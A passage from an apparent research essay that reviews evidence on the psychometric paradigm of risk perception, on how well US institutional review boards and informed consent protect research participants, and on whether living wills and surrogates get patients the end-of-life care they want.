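Finally, they rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and how far skill or care can prevent death. The other four covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

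The nine scales overlap. For example, hazards that seem new also tend to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that can stand in for all nine scales. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its "loading", and researchers name each factor after the scales with the highest loadings. Fischhoff and colleagues averaged the ratings over all participants before doing this, and two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the averages. Later researchers called these factors "unknown risk" and "dread risk".

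### Two hazards on the map

Food colouring and commercial aviation are a good example because they fall in opposite corners. The table gives their average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber's study on the seven scales that belong most clearly to one factor or the other. Two scales are reversed so that a higher number always means more unknown or more dreaded.

| Scale | Factor | Average of 30 hazards | Food colouring | Commercial aviation |
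|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is delayed | Unknown | 3.59 | 5.65 | 2.36 |
| Unknown to those exposed | Unknown | 2.99 | 5.04 | 2.63 |
| Unknown to science | Unknown | 2.40 | 3.23 | 2.10 |
| New | Unknown | 2.67 | 3.93 | 2.53 |
| Kills many at once | Dread | 3.19 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| Dreaded | Dread | 2.84 | 2.06 | 4.49 |
| Uncontrollable | Dread | 3.68 | 3.82 | 5.32 |

To combine the scales, we can divide each gap from the average by the scale's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. Food colouring is 2.06 points above average for delayed harm, and the standard deviation on that scale is 1.32, so it scores +1.6. Food colouring averages +1.9 on the four "unknown" scales and −0.4 on the three "dread" scales. Aviation averages −0.6 for unknown and +2.0 for dread, and nuclear power averages +0.9 for unknown and +2.5 for dread. These are simple averages, whereas a real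 factor analysis uses all nine scales and weights them.

The map helps to explain why participants scored nuclear power at 64 for risk and motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill many more people. But its two factors explained only 60 per cent of the variation in average perceived risk. Handguns got the highest risk score, 77, while aviation got only 34 despite ranking second on the dread factor. Participants in this study also rated unknown hazards as less risky than known ones they dreaded equally, which doesn't fit the popular summary that people fear whatever is new and unfamiliar.

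### What held and what changed

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans in 2013 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and dropped eight who were not reading the instructions. The ranking of the hazards had changed little since 1978, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, where 1 would mean an identical order. The nine scales again reduced to two factors, which accounted for 84 per cent of the variation.

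Dread accounted for 37 per cent of the variation, up from 21, and now included lack of choice and lack of control. Nuclear power, once an outlier on both factors, had fallen to tenth on the unknown factor. Vaccinations had risen on both. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that neither study was large enough to compare the two maps statistically.

Participants in 2013 were also more content with the risks around them. They judged only 26 per cent of the risks too high, compared with half in 1978. The 1978 participants had been willing to accept somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, which was weakly consistent with Starr's finding, but this result did not replicate. The failure is hard to interpret because some of the 2013 answers are odd. On average, participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but were almost content with the present risks of handguns and smoking. This may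 reflect a problem with the task or the data.

Researchers have used the same framework in Norway, Hungary, Korea and other countries, and Sjöberg, a critic, accepts that the replications gave very similar results. An English survey fit less well. For *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) interviewed 131 people in Norfolk about 13 hazards, using a slightly different set of nine scales. They found three factors, with dread spread across all of them, but warned that 13 hazards were too few for much confidence in the result.

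Two recent studies applied the scales to newer hazards. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including nine additions such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared again in the averages, but individual answers gave them only modest support. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The scales for catastrophe, dread and fatality always grouped together, as did the two scales about knowledge. For half of the topics, lack of control and lack of choice formed a third factor. So each factor seems to have a stable core of scales, but the grouping of the other scales varies.

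### The trouble with averages

Almost all of the good results come from averages over many people, and averaging makes relationships look stronger. Suppose everyone shares a sense of how dreadful each hazard is, and perceived risk follows this shared dread exactly. Each person's ratings of dread and risk also include personal quirks, which are unrelated to each other and have as much variance as the shared part. In the individual ratings, the correlation between dread and perceived risk is 0.5, so dread explains 25 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Averaging over 75 people mostly cancels the quirks, so the correlation rises to 0.99 and dread explains 97 per cent.

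Sjöberg puts the real figure for individuals at about 20 per cent, not the 60 or more that the averages suggest. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. In Norfolk, hazards that seemed unfair on average also seemed unacceptable on average, with a correlation of 0.78. But when Marris and colleagues compared individuals' answers, they found this link for only four of the 13 hazards.

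An average can also hide disagreement about what the question means. Accidents in the home got a middling score for voluntariness because 41 people thought the risk voluntary and 38 thought it involuntary. In focus groups, people interpreted "unknown to those exposed" in at least three ways. Some thought people were happier not knowing, some wanted more knowledge so that they could protect themselves, and some suspected that companies and governments were hiding the truth. The same participants often held all three views.

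The best reply to the critics is that they usually changed two things at once. They stopped averaging people's ratings, and they switched from asking why Anna finds nuclear power riskier than skiing to asking why she finds it riskier than Ben does. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two changes in a survey in Santiago, Chile, and found that each weakened the results by a similar amount. The critics were right about averaging, but part of the drop they reported came from comparing people, which the original study was not designed to do.

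*Risk Perception* (Siegrist and Árvai 2020), a review of 40 years of research, treats the characteristics of hazards and the characteristics of the people who perceive them as separate lines of work, both among the important ones. This seems right, because averages across people are what a regulator needs to predict which of 30 technologies will worry the public, but they are much less help to a doctor who wants to know why one parent refuses a vaccine.

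The map still explained individuals' ratings better than its main rival, cultural theory, which holds that people fear whatever threatens the kind of society they prefer. In the Norfolk survey, cultural theory explained at most 14 per cent of the variation in how people rated a hazard, while the nine scales explained 14 to 50 per cent for every hazard except war.

Two of Sjöberg's other objections are harder to answer. First, people may dread something because they think it is risky, rather than the reverse. Participants rate dread and risk in the same questionnaire, so the correlation cannot show which comes first. Second, the standard scales may omit something important. In two studies of nuclear risks, Sjöberg (2000), in *Perceived risk and tampering with nature*, found that the belief that a technology tampers with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the standard scales did.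 Once this belief was included, the standard scales added little or nothing to the prediction. Cause and effect are uncertain here too, since people who already fear nuclear power may be readier to call it unnatural. Even so, factor analysis can only summarise answers to the questions researchers ask, so repeating a study with the same nine scales cannot show whether an important one is missing.

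### What later work took from it

Hundreds of studies have used the ideas of dread and unknown risk, on subjects from avian flu to financial decisions. Many of them borrow the vocabulary or the scales without depending on the result. The affect heuristic, which Finucane and colleagues proposed in 2000, builds on it more clearly. They argued that people judge a technology's risk by their overall feeling about it, so something that feels bad will seem both riskier and less useful. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) replicated the experiment behind this proposal. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also found a very strong inverse link between risk and benefit in individual answers, although the 1978 and 2013 averages had shown almost none.

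Later authors have sometimes overlooked this difference. Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, says the 1978 study found a negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit, but the study reported little systematic relationship. Researchers have also been slow to test the competing explanations against each other. *Psychological Drivers of Individual Differences in Risk Perception*, which surveyed 2,919 people in Switzerland about 5G mobile networks, notes that no earlier study had compared the proposed causes in a single analysis of a large population sample.

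Many people concluded that experts count deaths while the public also cares about control, fairness and catastrophe, so quoting death rates will not calm anyone. The claim about the public is well supported. In Norfolk, average ratings of "riskiness" correlated only 0.33 with expected deaths but 0.69 with unacceptability. There is less support for the claim about experts, which according to Sjöberg came from a very small group of professional risk assessors who were not specialists in the hazards they judged. When he and others studied specialists, nuclear experts rated nuclear power as much safer than the public did, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same as the public did.

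None of this shows that risk communication works better when it follows the map. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) suspects that it sometimes works worse. He argues that many people doubt that science has all the answers, and that communicators will not remove that doubt by concentrating on respecting feelings and building good relations. His explanation is plausible, but it also rests mainly on surveys. To test either view, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either the death rates alone or a message about control and catastrophe, then compare what the two groups believed and did.

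## Bioethics: rules and review boards for research on people

Much of bioethics is about what people ought to do. Risk analysts can check a failure rate against an accident record, but no record of events can prove a moral rule false. But bioethicists also helped build a system to protect people who take part in research. American scientists who want to experiment on people generally need a review board's approval and the participants' informed consent. Both requirements are meant to keep participants safe and in charge of what happens to them, and whether they succeed is largely a question of fact.

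### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service's Tuskegee study followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis. The study's doctors told the men they were getting treatment, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. They published papers on the study for decades, and in 1969 a government panel made up almost entirely of doctors reviewed it and let it continue. It ended after a journalist told the public about it in 1972.

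Congress responded in 1974 by requiring institutions that wanted federal money for research on people to have review boards, and by creating a National Commission to work out ethical principles for such research. The commission's 1978 Belmont Report settled on three principles, which *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* lists as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means letting people decide freely whether to take part and giving extra protection to those who cannot decide. Beneficence means keeping harms low and benefits high. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly, so that researchers don't pick poor people or prisoners because they are easy to recruit.

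In June 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services and 15 other federal agencies adopted a uniform set of regulations known as the Common Rule. The rule requires review by an institutional review board, documented informed consent, and a written assurance from the institution that it will comply (Federal Register, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2024). The department revised the rule in 2017.

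### How four principles became the common language

Muehlhauser names the philosopher Tom Beauchamp as the Belmont Report's main author. Beauchamp and James Childress, both early recruits to the Kennedy Institute, wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Its four principles are respect for autonomy (letting people make their own decisions), non-maleficence (not harming them), beneficence and justice.

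Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. According to *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, users first specify what each principle means in the case at hand, then balance the principles against each other. Suppose Jehovah's Witness parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. Autonomy might mean here that adults can refuse blood for themselves, though it is debatable whether they can also refuse it for someone else. Beneficence means giving the child the blood. Most people would say beneficence outweighs autonomy in this case, but that is their own judgement, because the method does not set the weights.

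The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, attributes the book's success to its availability. Publishers had not produced textbooks before American medical schools began to require ethics courses in the 1970s and 1980s, because there was no market for them. When the courses began, instructors found Beauchamp and Childress's book available, and students and the first members of hospital ethics committees learned to talk about autonomy and beneficence from it. The book may well have been the best choice, but it had little competition, and Baker's account does not mention anyone comparing doctors who learned the four principles with doctors who learned something else.

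Baker blames the gap on the American Medical Association. From 1903 to the 1970s, it let each doctor interpret its ethical principles personally, so Congress and the courts had to look elsewhere for authoritative answers. In Europe, medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had less influence.

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resemble the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. He contrasts bioethics with cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates appealed to the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, which plausibly limited the growth of both fields. He cautions that his impressions of bioethics come from reading or skimming a few histories. Even if he and Baker are right about why the principles of bioethics spread, the same explanation could account for the spread of worse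 principles.

### What a review board does

A researcher sends the board a protocol (the full written plan of the study) and the consent form. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The 1969 panel that reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study is a good argument for including outsiders. If a study poses more than minimal risk, the board discusses it at a meeting. A study with minimal risk may qualify for expedited review.

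The board asks whether the researchers have kept the risks as low as they can, whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, whether they are recruiting fairly, and whether the consent form includes what people need to know. It can approve the study, demand changes or refuse. Afterwards it reviews amendments, injuries and complaints, and rechecks riskier studies at regular intervals.

The United States has about 2,300 of these boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most belong to universities, but independent boards, some with private equity investors, reviewed 48 per cent of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 per cent in 2012.

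### Do boards agree, and do they prevent harm?

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known comparison of boards. The comparison was an unplanned result of seeking approval for one study at 43 clinics for US military veterans. The study was observational, so nobody would receive an experimental treatment. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The process took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. About three-quarters of the sites demanded at least one resubmission, mostly over the wording of the consent form.

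This is poor reliability for boards that all work under the same federal regulations. However, 42 of the 43 sites let the study go ahead. The boards disagreed mainly about procedure, which delayed the research by months but probably made little difference to the participants. A riskier study would have been a more informative test of the boards' reliability.

Lidz and colleagues observed 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions as they reviewed 104 protocols. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Where the study posed more than minimal risk, 21 per cent of the reviews did not address ways of reducing it. Some members may have considered these points beforehand and seen no need to raise them. But weighing risks against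 benefits is a board's main job, and if members do it silently, nobody else can check their reasoning.

None of this shows whether participants come to less harm. Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of research on American boards found plenty about how boards differed, and called for research on how well they protect people. Little of that research has been done since. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* says that researchers have studied the system's burdens well and its benefits very little, partly because a harm that happened is easier to document than one that a board prevented.

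Weinberg's difficulty with rare events also applies to ethics review. Suppose that review halves the rate of serious avoidable injury, from 2 in 10,000 participants to 1 in 10,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a study would need about 235,000 people in reviewed research and as many in unreviewed research. Recruiting the second group would, rightly, be illegal for most purposes.

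Regulators have not found a way to measure how well review boards protect participants. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the health department's research protection office aims for three or four routine inspections of boards a year, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged 133. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, and neither agency had assessed how effective reviews are at protecting people. GAO recommended that the agencies bring people together to examine ways of measuring this, and use them as appropriate. The agencies held public meetings in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

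One of GAO's suggestions, mock protocols, deserves a proper trial. An auditor could write a fake study with a dangerous overdose, send it to 100 boards and count how many notice. The overdose is dangerous whatever the boards think, so this would be an outside test of their ability to catch plain errors. It would show much less about how well they judge close calls between risk and benefit.

### What people understand when they consent

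Informed consent is easier to study, because researchers can ask participants what they understood. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies for *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades*. About 76 per cent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 75 per cent understood the nature of the study. Only 53 per cent understood the idea of a placebo, 52 per cent understood randomisation, and 55 per cent could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over the 30 years.

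The pooled studies used different questions, and people can forget a fact after using it to decide. Still, someone who doesn't realise that chance will determine their treatment has misunderstood something basic about the trial. Boards also spend much of their effort on the wording of consent forms, which is awkward if participants still misunderstand the trial.

There is some useful knowledge about how to help people understand the research they are asked to join. *Improving Understanding in the Research Informed Consent Process* (Nishimura and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomised trials. Improved forms and longer conversations raised understanding, while videos and other multimedia had no clear effect. A review board that used these results would ask what the form says and how long the researchers plan to spend talking to each person.

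### One board instead of many

A trial at 40 hospitals used to need approval from as many as 40 boards. Under *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) now wants one board to review each multi-site study it funds, starting with grant applications from January 2018. The Common Rule's version took effect in January 2020. The FDA proposed a similar requirement in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), but as of February 2026, *Cooperative research* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations still left shared review optional for trials the FDA regulates.

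Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial network*, describe central ethics review at StrokeNet, a national stroke research network. One board at the University of Cincinnati has approved 13 of the network's main trials. Each hospital first has to sign an agreement to rely on that board. In 2014, the first 161 sites took a median of 27 days to sign. When the network replaced the agreements in 2022 and 2023, sites took more than 100 days on average, which Linke and colleagues attribute to a lack of urgency and out-of-date contact details. They also complain that some institutions add unnecessary reviews of their own.

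They conclude that the board became more efficient while still protecting participants. The gain in efficiency is plausible. For example, the board stopped requiring its approval for most changes of staff at individual hospitals, which had made up 29 of 48 amendments in one sample. But several of the authors work for the university that runs the board, and they had no comparison group and did not measure how well participants were protected. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research*, from April 2026, found too little data to compare central with local review on quality, satisfaction, resources or efficiency.

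A dispute in July 2026 was about the same missing evidence. Min-Fu Tsan, defending the boards, had argued that no data showed they delay trials, and that single-board review had removed the delays from multiple reviews. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce (2026) replied with a list of studies. In one, a board that reviewed protocols in "real time" cut its turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. Others, published after 2018, found that single-board review had shifted the burden or even increased it.

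Pearce has the stronger argument about delay. But Pearce also claims that delays cause more deaths than review prevents, which we can't know without an estimate of how many deaths review prevents. Without that estimate, Pearce's opponents can't show that the delays are worth it either. Reviewing a study at every site is one of the few practices this system has dropped, mainly because it caused delays and duplicated work. There was no good evidence on whether it made studies safer.

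### Do the principles guide decisions?

Some claims for the four principles are very strong. The British medical ethicist Raanan Gillon called them "four moral nucleotides" that could explain and justify all the moral norms of health care. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested the more modest claim that people who care more about a principle in general also judge cases differently.

Page asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia to read four cases, including the Jehovah's Witness transfusion and a patient's wish to die. The students rated how ethical the action in each case was on a scale from 1 to 7. Then they compared six principles two at a time, 15 pairs in all, saying which mattered more and by how much. Page got six principles by counting confidentiality and truth-telling separately from autonomy. She used the comparisons to calculate how much weight each student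 gave each principle, with each student's weights adding up to 1.

On average, the students gave non-maleficence a weight of 0.25, truth-telling 0.12 and the other four principles 0.15 or 0.16. Equal weights would have been about 0.17 each. The weights did not predict the students' judgements of the cases. The 24 correlations between weights and judgements ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant.

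With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. The students also weren't doctors, and their comparisons often contradicted each other. The average inconsistency score was about three times the recommended limit, although the average weights stayed the same when Page removed the most inconsistent students. Her result does fit an earlier study of Israeli social workers, who changed the importance they gave to each principle from case to case.

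A defender of the principles would say they should work this way. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank them, and how much autonomy matters is supposed to depend on who is refusing what. Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014) explain in *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* that the two philosophers ground the principles in a "common morality", basic values shared by everyone committed to morality. On this view, the principles are a common starting point. They remind a doctor who is thinking about the benefits of surgery to ask what the patient wants.

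I think this defence succeeds, but it makes the principles less powerful than Gillon suggested.

Two committees could apply the principles to the same case, weigh them differently and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. Westin and Nilstun applied the principles to the case of a heart patient and called their paper *Principles help to analyse but often give no solution*. Researchers could easily test whether the principles at least help people to notice more. They could give the same ten cases to 30 ethics committees, have half of them use the principles, and compare how much each group overlooked and how often the committees in each group agreed.

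### Has bioethics converged?

Bioethicists agree about some things. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States for *Bioethicists Today*. In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compared those results with their own survey of 200 scholars who write for or help edit bioethics journals.

The strongest consensus in the American survey was that a doctor must not give life-saving care to a competent adult who has refused it. In the other survey, 95 per cent agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse treatment that would benefit them. Smaller majorities in the American survey thought abortion permissible (87 per cent) and thought doctors may help patients who ask to end their lives (59 per cent). Questions about transgender people divided the 200 scholars most. Of them, 35 per cent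 agreed with allowing puberty blockers for children with gender dysphoria, 33.5 per cent disagreed and the rest could not say.

The scholars' answers differed greatly by religion. Among the 200 scholars, 60.5 per cent of theists but 10 per cent of atheists disagreed that abortion is permissible. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75 and 3.7 per cent. We would expect a smaller gap if the scholars had reached their answers by a shared method. The majority view on abortion may therefore reflect who becomes a bioethicist as much as the strength of the arguments. The agreement about refusing treatment is more impressive, because 95 per cent agreement leaves little room for a religious split.

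Hofmann (2024), in *Bioethics: No Method—No Discipline?*, argues that bioethics is not a discipline in the strict sense, because it lacks specific and well-established methodological rules. He notes that very few articles on what people ought to do contain a methods section. If the methods were just too familiar to need stating, bioethicists would still attack the methods of people they disagree with, and they rarely do. Hofmann also finds no separate sets of rules for different topics, such as euthanasia and reproductive technology. The field's institutes and professional qualifications don't make it a discipline in this sense either, since defining bioethics by them makes it whatever bioethicists do. He accepts that bioethics is a discipline on looser definitions, such as an area of knowledge, research and education.

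The philosopher Baruch Brody took a more favourable view when he accepted a lifetime achievement award from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities. Klugman reports in *Bioethics: The Revolution is Over* that Brody used Kuhn's terms to say that the field had entered a "normal" phase. The revolution had replaced doctors' paternalism with patients' autonomy and changed how scientists treat research subjects. Bioethicists were now applying those ideas to new technologies and epidemics, as scientists apply an accepted theory to new problems.

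Brody and Hofmann are largely compatible. Bioethicists share some conclusions, a vocabulary and many institutions, but they have no agreed way of reaching new conclusions. Klugman adds a more serious problem with the comparison to Kuhn's account of science. Observations that don't fit a scientific theory eventually count against it, but when people's behaviour doesn't fit an ethical theory, a bioethicist can reply that the theory describes how they ought to behave. Klugman also wonders why dozens of criticisms of the four principles have produced so few proposals to replace them.

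Data could at least expose mistakes about what ethical policies achieve, and bioethicists have been collecting more of it. Borry, Schotsmans and Dierickx (2006), in *Empirical research in bioethical journals*, found that the share of articles in nine journals that reported data rose from 5.4 per cent in 1990 to 15.4 per cent in 2003. But more than half of these studies were descriptive surveys, which usually record at one moment what people think or have experienced. The *Hastings Center Report* and the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, which come from the two leading early institutes, published eight empirical studies between them in those 14 years. Randomised trials of end-of-life interventions show that stricter tests are possible.

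### Are settled prohibitions knowledge?

Hardly anyone now defends the Tuskegee study. This agreement has lasted half a century, and federal regulations and the training of researchers depend on it. The prohibition on such studies has held up under this use, so it looks like a good candidate for accumulated knowledge.

"Holding up" means less for a moral rule than for a technical estimate. If engineers rely on a failure rate that is far too low, accidents will eventually expose the error, but a bad moral rule can last for centuries if the people who suffer under it have no say, as the long history of slavery shows. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts, but even those who believe in them need some way to tell whether people agree on a rule because it is right or because it suits them.

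A norm has better support when people with opposed starting points agree on it and when the people who bear the burdens agree too. The prohibition on deceiving sick people and withholding a cure easily meets both conditions, which gives it much better support than a vote among bioethicists would. Both conditions still rely on people's judgements, so they are not outside tests. The prohibition is therefore more accurately called a settled norm than reliable knowledge, though this does not reduce its authority.

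Other prohibitions depend partly on predictions. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists are less likely than the American public to think it permissible to compensate organ donors. Some opponents of payment say that it would put pressure on poor people or drive away volunteers. A carefully monitored trial in one region could show that either prediction is wrong, and opponents who relied on it would then have to change their minds or find another reason. The case against the Tuskegee study doesn't depend on the study's results, so no experiment could show that it is wrong.

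## Bioethics: advance directives for end-of-life care

An advance directive is a document in which people set out what medical care they want if they later become unable to decide for themselves. It comes in two main forms. A living will gives instructions about treatment, such as not to use a ventilator if the person is in a permanent coma. A durable power of attorney for health care names somebody, usually a relative, to make the decisions. Doctors call anyone who decides for a patient a surrogate.

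Bioethicists promoted living wills to extend autonomy, one of their four principles, to people who can no longer exercise it. Philosophers can debate whether a healthy person's instructions should bind the same person after a stroke. Unusually for an idea from bioethics, researchers have also run large randomised trials to test whether planning ahead gets patients the care they would have chosen.

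### Five things that must go right

*Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) lists five conditions that living wills must meet to work as a policy. People must have one, know what treatment they will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. If each condition were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be met only about a third of the time.

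Even the second step is harder than it looks. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a fit older woman who insisted that she would never want to be "on machines". When the interviewer asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she had a chance of getting back to normal, she was no longer certain, but a living will signed before that question would have recorded a flat refusal.

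American lawmakers promoted advance directives before finding out how often the steps succeed. Daniel Callahan, who helped found the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told KFF Health News for *Living Wills Often Ignored* that in the 1970s there was "a great confidence that there were some simple reforms that would help". In 1990 Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals and other medical institutions to tell patients about advance directives. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an estimate that hospitals spent about $100 million just to start complying. The best-known trial of end-of-life planning began enrolling patients in 1992, two years after the Act passed.

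### The SUPPORT trial

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results of the SUPPORT trial. The whole project followed 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Within six months, 47 per cent of them had died.

For the first two years, the researchers only observed. Fewer than half the doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. Doctors wrote 46 per cent of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate or severe pain at least half the time.

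The researchers then ran a trial with 4,804 new patients, assigning groups of doctors at random. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of survival and disability, and of the likely outcome of CPR. A specially trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to find out what the patient wanted, encourage pain control and help with planning.

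The intervention changed almost nothing. In the intervention group, 40 per cent of patients discussed CPR with their doctors, compared with 37 per cent in the control group. Doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no earlier, and patients spent about as long in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died. Reported pain was slightly higher, if anything. The most encouraging result was that doctors' knowledge of who did not want resuscitation was 1.22 times as good as in the control group. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.49, so the true effect could have been nothing or a fairly large improvement.

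This intervention offered patients much more than a form, so its failure is more informative. It did not test whether planning years before a crisis would help, because the patients were already very ill.

### How well relatives predict what patients want

If a patient has no living will, somebody else has to decide, so a living will is useful only if it improves on that person's decision. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma, so they ask conscious patients what they would want in hypothetical situations, and separately ask their relatives to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes that surrogates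 chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and that earlier discussions of the patient's wishes made no significant difference.

A raw percentage like this can also overstate surrogates' accuracy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who were asked about treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been more accurate. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

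Fagerlin and Schneider describe a randomised trial of whether a living will helps others predict what treatment a patient would want. Elderly patients' surrogates, mostly spouses and children, were right about 70 per cent of the time, whether or not they could consult one. But emergency doctors who had never met the patients predicted better when they had the document. So a living will may be most useful to people with no close relatives, a much smaller group than the one the law covers.

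Talking about a patient's preferences might work better than writing them down, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In a later randomised trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement between patients and surrogates held steady or rose on all 12 questions after a doctor-led discussion, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

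### How stable the wishes are

Even a clear living will is no use if the patient has changed their mind. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study of 18 women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia. Their preferences shifted towards pain relief during active labour and shifted back afterwards, when they thought about the next child. For life-sustaining treatment, an analysis of 11 studies found that 71 per cent of preferences stayed the same, with a range of 57 to 89 per cent.

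A more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found less stability than earlier reviews. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked. Murali and colleagues conclude that earlier reviews found stability because most studies had asked patients only twice.

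Mistakes in patients' answers could explain part of this. Suppose patients' wishes never change, but one answer in ten is a slip. If researchers ask twice, 18 per cent of patients will give inconsistent answers, and if they ask seven times, 52 per cent will. That is also an increase of about 7 points for each extra question, even though no patient has changed their mind.

Slips can't explain all the changes, because several of the studies linked changes to patients' health, mood or understanding of their illness. But counting everyone who ever wavered exaggerates the problem for living wills, because a living will only needs to match what the patient wants when somebody has to act on it. The older figure of 71 per cent is closer to measuring that.

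### The case against the living will

By 2004, Fagerlin and Schneider had enough evidence to argue that the policy had failed at every step. Only about 18 per cent of Americans had a living will. In one study of dialysis patients, all the patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 per cent had one. In another study, 201 elderly people chose a treatment 12 per cent of the time when researchers described it negatively and 30 per cent of the time when they described it positively. Of 182 hospital patients who had completed a living will before admission, only 26 per cent had charts that recorded it accurately.

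They also found little evidence that living wills affected care. In one study, patients with and without directives had similar tests, operations, lengths of stay and costs. Doctors rarely ignored a directive outright, but they often did not consider a patient hopelessly ill until treatment already looked pointless, and by then the instruction to stop it made no difference.

Fagerlin and Schneider wanted Congress to repeal the 1990 Act. They thought living wills might still benefit a patient with a clear diagnosis, an imminent crisis and firm views, so they did not want to abolish them altogether. For most people they recommended powers of attorney, which are simpler and cheaper and leave the decision to somebody who knows the current situation.

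The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than the evidence against living wills. The article reports that surrogates guess patients' wishes wrong nearly a third of the time. It also cites a study in which, in 30 of 39 cases, the person making the decisions was not the one the patient had appointed. A better argument for surrogates is that many patients want them to decide. In SUPPORT, 78 per cent of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor, even if that decision went against the patient's stated preference.

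### From documents to conversations

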